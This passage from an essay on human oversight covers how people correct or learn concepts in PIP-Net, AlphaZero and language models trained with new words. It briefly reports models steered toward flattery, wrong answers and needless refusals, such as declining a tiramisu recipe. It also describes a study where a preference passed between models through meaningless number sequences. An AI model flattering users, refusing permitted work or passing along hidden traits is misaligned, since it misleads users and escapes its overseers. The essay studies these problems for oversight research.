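Six computer science students marked concepts to remove from PIP-Net, whose concepts they saw as image patches, and from models whose concepts were phrases. The tasks were to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and to tell cats from dogs with the indoor or outdoor setting as the confound. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the group of photographs where it did worst.

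| | Birds, patches | Birds, phrases | Cats and dogs, patches | Cats and dogs, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 71.9 | 25.8 | 52.4 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 13.9 | 55.0 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 33.2 | 53.3 | 84.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | – | 52.4 | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 51.9 | 57.3 | 89.3 |

CBDebug had the best results in every column, though they varied considerably between sessions. Removal alone improved PIP-Net slightly but made the models with phrases much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because those models had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so they had fewer remaining concepts to use.

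ProtoPDebug worked well in Bontempelli and colleagues' tests but made almost no difference in Enouen and Galhotra's. Each method has done best in the paper that proposed it. Enouen and Galhotra's comparison may not be fair, because they applied ProtoPDebug to PIP-Net, and it was designed for ProtoPNet.

The two students who worked on each trained model agreed far more about patches than about phrases. For patches, they agreed 97.9% of the time on birds and 82.4% on cats and dogs, compared with 51.4% and 44.8% for phrases. The question about phrases was vaguer, since they had to decide whether something was irrelevant to the prediction, while for patches they only had to check whether the concept focused on the right animal. So people can consistently correct unnamed concepts, at least when the question is easy.

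### Confounds that anyone can name

The people in these studies saw concepts as pictures, but they corrected them by applying rules in words that anyone could have written before the network existed. Donnelly and colleagues told participants to look for coloured squares. Bontempelli and colleagues asked whether a patch showed the bird or the background. The students looked for concepts that missed the animal, and the raters for R3 had a rubric.

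The results are still useful, because many real confounds, such as text on an X-ray or a ruler beside a lesion, are easy to name. They also show that a network can learn from a correction that contains only pictures. But nobody in these four studies corrected a tacit concept, so the studies don't show whether a birder could repair a prototype for sparrows that "look wrong" when all she can say about a match is that it doesn't have the look.

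The pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study came closer to correcting a concept through examples when they refined a search by picking images with a "silky" pattern. They could see at once whether each change had helped, whereas an expert who corrects a bottleneck will never see most of the cases her correction affects.

Researchers could test this properly with mammograms. They could train a network on radiologists' first impressions, then spoil some of its concepts by adding images from healthy women to those concepts' examples. Radiologists would mark the matches that look wrong, without explaining why. If their corrections improved the network's predictions of later cancer diagnoses more than the same number of random corrections did, that would be evidence that people can repair a concept they can't describe.

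### What a wrong correction does

Human corrections need to be compared with random ones because a wrong correction can go unnoticed. Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes from networks trained on birds, cars and dogs, and Proto-RSet kept test accuracy steady throughout. This is reassuring for an overseer who fears breaking the model, but it also means she can't use accuracy to check whether she removed the right prototypes. She could delete dozens of good ones, and the only sign would be larger weights on the remaining prototypes.

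Removals can do more harm with other methods. With ProtoPDebug, the same participants' removals sometimes lowered accuracy substantially. Enouen and Galhotra also used the language model GPT-3.5 to choose which phrases to remove, and it removed more than the students did. Removal alone then lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group of birds from 25.8% to 2.5%, compared with 13.9% after the students' removals. CBDebug's retraining raised it to 58.3%, so removing too much did no lasting harm in this case. Enouen and Galhotra still warn that inaccurate feedback can undermine the gains.

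A mistaken correction can also affect other photographs. Suppose a prototype responds to the feet of a gull standing in shallow water. People see mostly water in the highlighted box and call it background, so ProtoPDebug forbids the whole cut-out, including the feet. The forgetting loss, which is meant to keep the network from relearning a confound, then pushes that species' prototypes away from anything similar in every photograph, in later rounds too. This would stop the network from learning about feet.

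Bontempelli and colleagues required several people to agree, which removes careless mistakes but wouldn't help if everyone misread the box in the same way. With a gull's feet, someone could later notice the error in the forbidden cut-outs and say what it was. But if the concept were tacit, a second expert could only report that the cut-outs looked fine to her.

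## Can examples carry a concept from a superhuman system to people?

In the correction studies, people already knew what the model should have learned, even if they knew only that it should look at the bird. A system that outperforms every person may use concepts that nobody has, so people have to learn a concept from its examples before they can judge it. Chess is a good domain for testing this because programs have played better than people since the 1990s, and a good move is easier to verify than a good diagnosis.

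In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. They then used example positions to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards, but it is much less clear that they learned the concepts. Before the teaching began, the method had also discarded most of the concepts it found.

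### A direction that separates good plans from worse ones

AlphaZero consists of a network and a search. For each position, the network suggests moves and estimates how the game will end. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, called lines, and AlphaZero chooses its move based on the results. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain a plan, not just a single position, so they compared the lines AlphaZero preferred with lines it rated lower.

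They looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version's Elo chess rating was 75 points higher, which means it would score about 61% against the other. A difference in their choices probably involves something AlphaZero learned late in training.

After each move in a line, the network has an embedding of the new position. A concept is a vector v that solves this problem:

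minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

so that v · (embedding on the preferred line) ≥ v · (embedding on the inferior line) after every move

The problem is convex, so a program can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours. Minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, as it does for the strengths in a sparse autoencoder. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some minimum amount.)

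In an invented example, embeddings have two numbers and the gap has to be at least 1.

| | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |

The solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 after both moves. The concept is "more of the first number", and the second number doesn't affect it. Subtracting one average from the other, as some researchers do for CAVs, would have given (2, 0.5), which uses both numbers.

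A single pair of lines is consistent with many vectors, since one of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers. They therefore added more inferior lines, which branch off the preferred line at later moves. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero valued about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

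To find examples of a concept, they ran AlphaZero's search on other positions and kept those where, after every move, the same vector scored the preferred line at least as high as an inferior one. In our small example, a position where the two lines always differ by (1, −6) would qualify, because the first number is higher on the preferred line and the large difference in the second doesn't matter. Two examples of the same concept can therefore look very different on the board.

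### Teaching a weaker network first

Many of these vectors represent ideas that people already know, or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The first tests whether examples can teach the concept to another network. As the student, Schut and colleagues used the latest version of AlphaZero saved during training that picked the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

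For the concepts they kept, the student learned much more from the examples than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. But training on the examples also improved the student's play in random positions more than training on random positions did. The examples may therefore have been better for learning chess in general, as well as for learning one concept. Comparing them with examples of a different concept would have separated the two effects.

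The second filter tests for novelty. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had found that many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, even though it never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues therefore gave the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own, and worked out the main directions in which each set of embeddings varied. For each concept they computed

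novelty = error in rebuilding v from the human games' directions − error in rebuilding v from AlphaZero's directions

They kept the concept only if this was positive no matter how many directions they used.

In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, positions from human games varied in 7,857 independent directions and positions from AlphaZero's games in 8,269, which left some room for new concepts. The human positions had varied slightly more in the network's input. But "novel" here means only that a concept fits positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. An idea that players know well but seldom get the chance to use could therefore count as novel. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material, and say that the new part may be how and where AlphaZero applies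 them.

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 of every 1,000 concepts would pass both.

### Four grandmasters

All four players held or had held a world championship title and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published results don't show which player got which score.

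The study had three phases. First the players tried to find the best move in a set of example positions, or puzzles. Then they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player had three or four concepts, different from the other players'. Each concept had four puzzles in the first phase and four in the last, assigned at random.

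| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. Nearly half of the total gain came from the first player, who had solved none of the puzzles at the start.

Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of four. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If we treat each concept as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than reported. If gains and losses were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing at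 least eight gains among the ten concepts where scores changed.

The players' comments suggest they took the ideas seriously. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and described one solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". One player said that a position was very complicated and that it was not easy to understand what to do.

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster put it on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in the position of that pawn. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. Here White comes out better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

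The version without the pawn on h6 is a near miss, and comparing the two versions is a better way to show why the detour matters than adding another winning example.

The connection between this puzzle and others for the same concept is harder to describe. In a second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they admit that the exact connection between the two puzzles may not be clear. A reader of the Lichess post complained that they couldn't see it, and the blogger replied that the concept was a kind of mixture of easier ones. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two afterward, and called one of the ideas "useful" but "not natural".

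### Did they learn the concepts?

The players could have improved without learning any of the concepts, because by the last phase they had spent a long time on very difficult puzzles. The study had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, which would have served the same purpose as the uninstructed novices in Biederman and Shiffrar's study of chick sexing.

A world champion seems unlikely to learn much from practicing on a few dozen puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that AlphaZero's solutions primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They argue that top players are less susceptible to this because they routinely search for such moves anyway. But the concepts came from positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero had preferred another move, so the obvious move in these puzzles was probably often wrong. A player who learned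 only to distrust the obvious move could have done better on every concept.

The way the players saw the puzzles makes it more plausible that they learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style instead of the separate concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together, so learning the three or four concepts would have meant correctly sorting a mixed set of 12 or 16 positions in their heads. That would be impressive, and a general lesson would not have required it. An overseer who studies a prototype at least knows that all its pictures illustrate the same thing.

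Schut and colleagues could have tested whether the gain came from the specific concept without recruiting more players. Each player had several concepts, so they could have withheld AlphaZero's lines for one of them until the study was over. If the player improved just as much on the withheld concept, the gain would have come from practice or from a general lesson. They made a roughly similar comparison for the student network, using random positions, but not for the players.

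With four puzzles per concept in each phase, one unusually easy puzzle in the last phase would raise a concept's score by 25 points. Assigning puzzles to phases at random makes differences in difficulty equally likely to help or hurt, but it can't make them small in a study of this size. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and present the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

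Schut and colleagues measured success by whether the players chose AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable because AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, but a player who found a different, equally good move would have got no credit. They also asked the players to summarise their thinking at each stage, which may help to distinguish moves the players understood from lucky guesses.

A correct move is also only indirect evidence that a grandmaster has learned the concept. Grandmasters can calculate far ahead, so they might find AlphaZero's move in one position without noticing what that position has in common with others. Asking them to sort new positions by concept would have tested more directly whether they recognised the concepts.

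However, the study may underestimate what examples can teach. The players had limited time, and they learned from AlphaZero's preferred lines, even though each concept is partly defined by the contrast with inferior lines. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. Players would then find out why a natural move fails, as a contrast set is meant to show.

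### The concepts that were thrown away

Before any player saw a puzzle, Schut and colleagues discarded the concepts that a student network had failed to learn from examples, so the result doesn't show whether people could learn those concepts. Discarding them was sensible, because the researchers wanted to show that some new concepts can be taught and had only a little of four grandmasters' time. But an overseer might want to know what share of a superhuman system's concepts people could learn, and the study can't be used to estimate that, even roughly.

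Suppose a system has 1,000 concepts and people can learn only 20 of them. If a filter selects exactly those 20 for a study, people will learn every concept they are shown. The result would be the same if people could learn all 1,000, so the study can't show how many of the system's concepts people can learn.

We also can't assume that people couldn't learn the discarded 97.6%. Some were probably familiar ideas, or applied to only one position. Some concepts had no suitable student, perhaps because earlier versions of AlphaZero already applied them. Schut and colleagues don't separate these from the concepts that a student failed to learn, and only the concepts that a student failed to learn might include inaccessible ones.

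A concept that a student network can learn may still be inaccessible to people. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it already represented positions much as its teacher did. A grandmaster might not see a pattern that is easy to express in that representation. The players did no better on five of the 13 concepts that passed both filters, but with so few puzzles we can't tell whether those concepts were beyond them or their last puzzles were harder.

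The opposite mistake is also possible, because people might learn some concepts that the student couldn't. The student learned by adjusting its weights to match AlphaZero's moves, while a grandmaster can reason about why a move works and connect it with other games.

The search also missed some concepts. It could find only those that correspond to a direction in the embedding, and it looked for only one concept behind each plan, although a plan may have several.

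None of this gives anyone control over AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues extracted the concepts after training, and AlphaZero's moves never had to pass through them as they would through a bottleneck. A grandmaster who had learned a concept might anticipate some of AlphaZero's plans, but couldn't change its move by correcting the concept's value in a position, as a radiologist can change a bottleneck model's prediction by correcting the value of "bone spur". We could put the vectors into a bottleneck, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with CAVs. But if we used only the few that passed both filters, the program would probably play much worse, because it would lose everything else AlphaZero learned.

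### Other chess programs, and Go

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues applied a similar method to another strong chess network, which chooses moves without searching ahead. They looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, but did not teach people any concepts, so the study tests only the method for finding them.

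The vectors distinguished positions with a concept from positions without it with 77% to 86% accuracy. For well-defined concepts, accuracy was about 80% to 85% in the early layers, but by the fifteenth of the network's 18 layers it was mostly between 50% and 65%, not much better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's processing becomes more alien as it approaches a decision. Alternatively, the network may have already used the human concepts by the late layers and kept only what it needs to choose a move. Either way, people may be least likely to recognise concepts found in the late layers, which is where Schut and colleagues looked for new ones.

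The same vectors were also 4 to 11 points less accurate on Chess960, a version of chess that starts with the back-row pieces in a random order. Control of the centre means the same thing in both games, so a vector can identify the same concept less accurately in one kind of position than in another. The vectors for AlphaZero's concepts could have the same weakness, which would be harder to detect because nobody has an independent definition of those concepts to check the vectors against.

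People were learning from these programs before anyone extracted a concept vector. DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, made a move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that surprised both Lee and the commentators. Human Go players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues. In chess, players have picked out patterns from AlphaZero's games by hand, and the book *Game Changer* analyses some of them in detail.

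This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system's play, and it covers far more people and a much longer period than a study of four grandmasters. But it doesn't show that a set of examples can convey a particular concept. Go players could choose which games to study, discuss them with one another, and keep any idea that won games, even one that AlphaGo didn't use. An overseer would need to learn the concept that the system actually uses.

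*AI Finds A Way* also notes that models can now explain their moves in English. An explanation could describe what several positions have in common, which the grandmasters had to work out for themselves. It could also misdescribe the concept, as the name "fuel nozzle" did for a feature that responded to chainsaw handles. A learner could check for this by using the explanation to predict the program's moves in new positions, including some where it implies a move other than the obvious one.

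## What can an overseer check who recognises a concept but cannot describe it?

A grandmaster might be able to find AlphaZero's moves but not say what they have in common, and a birder might know only that a sparrow "looks wrong". Both recognise a concept they can't describe. How much of a model's behaviour they could check depends on the task and on how often they are right.

### What people learn from strings of letters

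Arthur Reber began the study of this kind of knowledge in 1967 with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for stringing letters together. In a typical experiment, people study strings that follow the rules without being told that rules exist. The experimenter then tells them this and asks them to judge whether new strings follow the rules. According to *Implicit learning*, a review of the field, people usually do better than chance but can't state the rules.

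People can do better than chance and still make many mistakes. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which ten people got 65% right on strings where they said they were literally guessing, compared with 50% expected by chance. With so few people, the true average could be anywhere from about 51% to 79%. Their confidence also showed no link to their accuracy, although a group this small could hide a modest one.

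The survey prints some strings from one grammar: XMXRTTVTM, VTTVTRM, XMMXRVM, VTVTM and XXRVTM. Even without knowing the rules, we can notice that some pairs of letters, such as VT and XR, recur. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, argued that people learn these pairs and not the rules. Someone who knew only the pairs might accept TMXR, because TM, MX and XR all occur in the five strings, although TM occurs only at the end. When Perruchet and Pacteau tested strings like this, with permitted pairs in forbidden places, people judged them extremely poorly, though still better than chance. In another experiment, the pairs that people could recognise were enough to explain how well they sorted grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

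*A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* describes people who studied only a list of pairs, from which they could not have worked out any higher-level rules. They produced the same pattern of results that Reber and a colleague had taken as evidence of abstract knowledge.

Researchers also dispute what counts as being unable to describe something. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that the rules people offered when asked freely couldn't account for how they sorted strings, but their judgements of isolated parts of the strings could. So people may know more than they say in answer to an open question. A birder who can't say why a sparrow looks wrong might still do well if we showed her the tail and the wing separately and asked about each.

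Psychologists still disagree about whether people also learn abstract rules this way. *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes* cites experiments in which people applied what they had learned to quite different material, and other work that attributes this to the new material's similarity to remembered strings or fragments. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* describes the demonstrations on both sides as credible. Even with the question unsettled, an overseer should be wary of familiar parts in a new arrangement, because recognition built on fragments is likely to fail there.

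### Flagging, vetoing and checking for consistency

An overseer who can recognise a concept seems well placed to notice when the model scores it wrongly. If the model scores a photograph high for "looks wrong" and the birder sees nothing wrong with the bird, she flags the score. Most scores will be right, so the usefulness of her flags depends heavily on her accuracy. Suppose a concept's score is wrong on 50 of 1,000 photographs, and she is equally accurate on right and wrong scores.

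| Her accuracy | Wrong scores flagged | Correct scores flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 33 | 333 | 9% |
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 98% | 49 | 19 | 72% |

Professional chick sexers, who reach 98% accuracy on live birds, could find a concept's misfires. Someone with 65% accuracy would raise so many false alarms that the real misfires would be hard to pick out. A majority vote of 29 such people would be right about 95% of the time if their mistakes were independent. That might be worthwhile for a benchmark, but hardly for every photograph a model processes.

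Weak recognition is more useful for vetoing a whole concept than for flagging a single case, because an overseer can look at many pictures before she decides on a veto, so her mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose she looks at 25 pictures that activate a concept, and either all of them have the look she wants or none do. If she judges each picture with 65% accuracy and her mistakes are independent, her majority verdict will be right about 94% of the time. Real concepts are often mixtures, which are harder to judge. And if what she vetoed reappears in another concept, she has to recognise it again.

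An overseer can check whether a model applies a concept consistently by rating a batch of cases herself and comparing her ratings with the model's scores. She doesn't need to know what the concept is for, only whether each case has it. But her own ratings vary. In measurement theory, the correlation between a perfectly stable score and an unstable rating can't be expected to exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. When radiologists glimpsed the same mammograms twice, the typical reader's ratings had a reliability of 0.52, so a network that had captured exactly what she responds to would still correlate with one round of her ratings at only about 0.72. She would see many disagreements and couldn't tell which were the network's errors. The average rating of all 39 readers had a reliability of 0.96, which raises the limit to 0.98.

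### New cases, good reasons and second opinions

An overseer who recognises a concept can check the case in front of her, but a description is much more useful for predicting what the model will do in future cases. Suppose the model uses "striped breast" as evidence against the chipping sparrow. A birder who knows this can search her memory for birds with striped breasts and predict that the model will have trouble with young chipping sparrows, which have streaked breasts although the adults don't. If she could recognise the concept but not describe it, she would have to wait until the model was shown young birds to discover the problem.

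She could instead collect photographs of young birds and run the model on them. This can be better than predicting from a rule, since people often misjudge what follows from a rule. But somebody has to think of testing young birds first, which is harder without a description. There may also be no correct labels to check the model's answers against. If her recognition rests on fragments, as Perruchet and Pacteau suggest, she may be no more reliable than the model on a new kind of bird.

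It is even harder to judge whether a concept no one can describe is a good reason for a decision. In medicine, a track record helps a lot. If a concept predicts biopsy results at several hospitals, a doctor has reason to rely on it even if no one can describe it. There is some reason to trust radiologists' first impressions in this way, because they do better than chance on mammograms taken two years before a diagnosis.

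A track record isn't enough for every use, though. A loan officer might sort photographs of applicants into those who "look unreliable" and those who don't, and a model might learn the look from her. Even if the look predicted missed payments, it might consist largely of skin colour or cheap clothes. We could edit the skin colour in the photographs and check whether the officer's and the model's judgments change, but this would catch only the confounds we thought to test. The bank also couldn't explain a refusal to an applicant except by showing her photographs of other people.

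An overseer who objects to a concept usually has to convince somebody else, such as a colleague or a regulator. If she can't describe the concept, she can still teach it with examples. A birder, for instance, could show a second birder photographs of birds that have a certain look and birds that don't. If the second birder then sorts new photographs the same way she does, the look is probably real, but the model may still be wrong to use it.

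The lack of a description causes the most trouble when overseers disagree. Suppose the two birders differ on 12 photographs out of 100. Each can only repeat her verdict, whereas a description might help them discover that one of them counts faint streaks and the other doesn't, and settle on a policy. Editing the pictures could also help. We could take a disputed photograph and change one feature at a time until the birders agree, and the feature whose change produces agreement is probably the one they were weighing differently. This would be practical for streaks, but much less so for a texture that runs through a whole mammogram.

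The overseer also can't write a rule for the concept, but someone else may be able to, as the researchers who compared a chick sexer's circled photographs did. She can then test the rule using only her ability to recognise the concept. If a colleague suggests that the sparrows look wrong because they hold their tails too low, she can look for low-tailed sparrows that look fine to her, and a few of them would refute the suggestion. She can therefore reject a bad description even though she couldn't have come up with a good one, so it's worth having a supply of candidate descriptions, which a language model can easily produce.

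### Training a new word on examples

One way to get a model to describe a concept is to teach it a new word from examples and then ask what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. They added one word to its vocabulary, initially giving the word the same embedding as an unrelated existing word, such as "accurate" or "single". They then collected pairs of answers to ordinary questions, one that showed the concept and one that was typical of the model, and put "Give me a ___ answer" after each question, with the new word in the blank. Training made the model more likely to give the first kind of answer than the second. It changed only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

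To see how well this worked, they computed

gap closed = (score with the new word − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

The short-answer concept is scored by word count. Gemma's answers were normally about 787 words long, and the training examples were about 90. The new word closed 105% of that gap, which works out to answers of about 55 words.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what each word meant. Gemma answered twelve open questions, and a stronger model, Gemini, condensed the answers into a definition. Gemma also listed synonyms. Nobody had trained it on descriptions of the concepts, so it might not have given sensible answers. Hewitt and colleagues warn that such definitions may be hallucinated or unrelated to the word's effect. They therefore tested each definition by substituting it for the word and measuring how much of the gap it closed, which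 they call plug-in evaluation.

| What the word asks for | Training started from | Word | Definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | "accurate" | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | "accurate" | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | "accurate" | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | "single" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | "single" | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | "single" | 95% | 76% | 44% |
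| Wrong answers | "single" | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average the definitions closed 83% of the gap, nearly as much as the words themselves (92%). This is a useful check, since a hallucinated definition would normally have no effect. But it only shows that the definitions work on a model, not that they would work on a human overseer, which is what she needs.

The definition for wrong answers, for example, told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut its answers short and include misspellings. This closed 127% of the gap, because gibberish counts as incorrect. But the training examples were deliberately incorrect answers, and someone who knew only the definition would look for nonsense and might accept a fluent answer that was false.

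Synonyms can mislead people even more. One of the synonyms Gemma produced for the word that asks for a single sentence was "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. On another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models associate "lack" with short answers but people don't, so an overseer who read that the concept meant "lack" would not understand it any better.

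Some synonyms also seem to be left over from the word that training started from. Training for the short-answer word started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Training for the word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Plug-in evaluation showed that the second set described its concept poorly, since it closed at most 5% of the gap. The first set closed 27% to 57%, presumably because a request for a precise answer also makes Gemma briefer. An overseer could easily take those scores as partial confirmation that the concept is about precision.

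A model can also define one unfamiliar word with another. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a new word to mean answers suited to young schoolchildren. When asked to describe such answers, their model sometimes used "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word itself, which no training answer had contained.

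### An examination for definitions

As with the feature descriptions in *SAEExplainer*, the best check on a definition is whether people can use it on new cases. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, wrote a set of questions that is useful for this, although they had another purpose. They teach a model a new word for a harmful trait, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports, so that they can tie the trait to the word and then remove the word before anyone uses the model. To give the word a rich meaning, they train it on matched pairs of answers to the same request, one with the trait and one without. They ask whether an answer shows the trait, which of two answers shows more of it, and which of three changes would make it disappear.

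We could ask the same questions of an overseer who has read the model's definition but seen no examples. If she can tell which answers show the concept and which change would remove it, the definition is at least partly right. The question about changes is the hardest, because she has to know which feature matters, not just what usually comes with it. For example, someone who thought that wrong answers were gibberish would want to correct the spelling, which would leave the answer wrong.

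An overseer who already recognises the concept can also compare her answers with those of a colleague who has only the definition. Where they differ, either the definition or her recognition is wrong, and those are the cases to discuss. Hewitt and colleagues tested their definitions on models, and their study would be worth repeating with people in place of the models.

So far, people could have described most of these concepts in English. In Park and colleagues' study, plain instructions closed 86% of the gap for child-friendly answers, while the new word closed 69%. The method is more interesting when the concept comes from the model. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the best and worst of them, to capture what Gemma rates highly. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this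 sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. Gemma gives most answers a 4, so much of the difference may come from the bad ones, which included a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe for safety reasons.

Most people wouldn't have guessed that a model's idea of a terrible answer is an unnecessary refusal, and calling the concept "good" would have hidden this. The position paper argues that a new word for the concept reminds people that they may not yet understand it. But the researchers discovered the refusal by reading an answer, so the word let them ask for examples, and they still had to interpret the examples themselves. They acknowledge that new words don't guarantee that an explanation accurately reflects the model's concept.

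### When nobody can recognise the concept

An overseer probably can't learn to recognise some concepts even though they are easy to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on answers that have a higher probability under Gemini than a reference answer does. With this word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had five examples in its prompt. An overseer who read a thousand of these answers would probably learn little about how to recognise them, beyond the fact that short answers often qualify. She could still check any answer by using Gemini to compare its probability with the reference answer's.

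Inaccessible concepts that also lack such a measurement are harder to check. Hewitt and colleagues and Park and colleagues both cite a 2025 study by Cloud and others, in which a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The sequences seem meaningless to people. We know they carry the preference only because the researchers gave it to the first model and tested the second for it. An overseer who had only the sequences could spend months comparing them with sequences from an ordinary model and still not detect it.

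Hewitt and colleagues suggest distilling concepts like this into new words. If a model trained on the number sequences generated a description linking its new word to owls, people could confirm the description with plug-in evaluation. They would then know what the sequences do, even if they couldn't recognise one. That would be a considerable achievement, but it would depend entirely on the model having an English word for the concept, as it does for owls.

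It is hard to be sure that a concept belongs in this group, because failed lessons can make it reasonable to give up but can't prove that nobody will ever learn it. The position paper borrows the idea of proximity from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what learners can do with help but not yet alone. A grandmaster may be able to learn a concept that a novice can't, and grandmasters who can't learn a concept today may be able to once someone has taught them two or three simpler ones.

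Until someone recognises the concept, most of the remedies in this section are unavailable. A panel has nothing to vote on, and nobody can say whether an edited case still shows the concept or test a proposed definition against cases they recognise. An overseer can still change the concept's score, or remove the concept, and measure how the model's answers change. This tells her how much the concept matters, which she could learn without looking at any examples.
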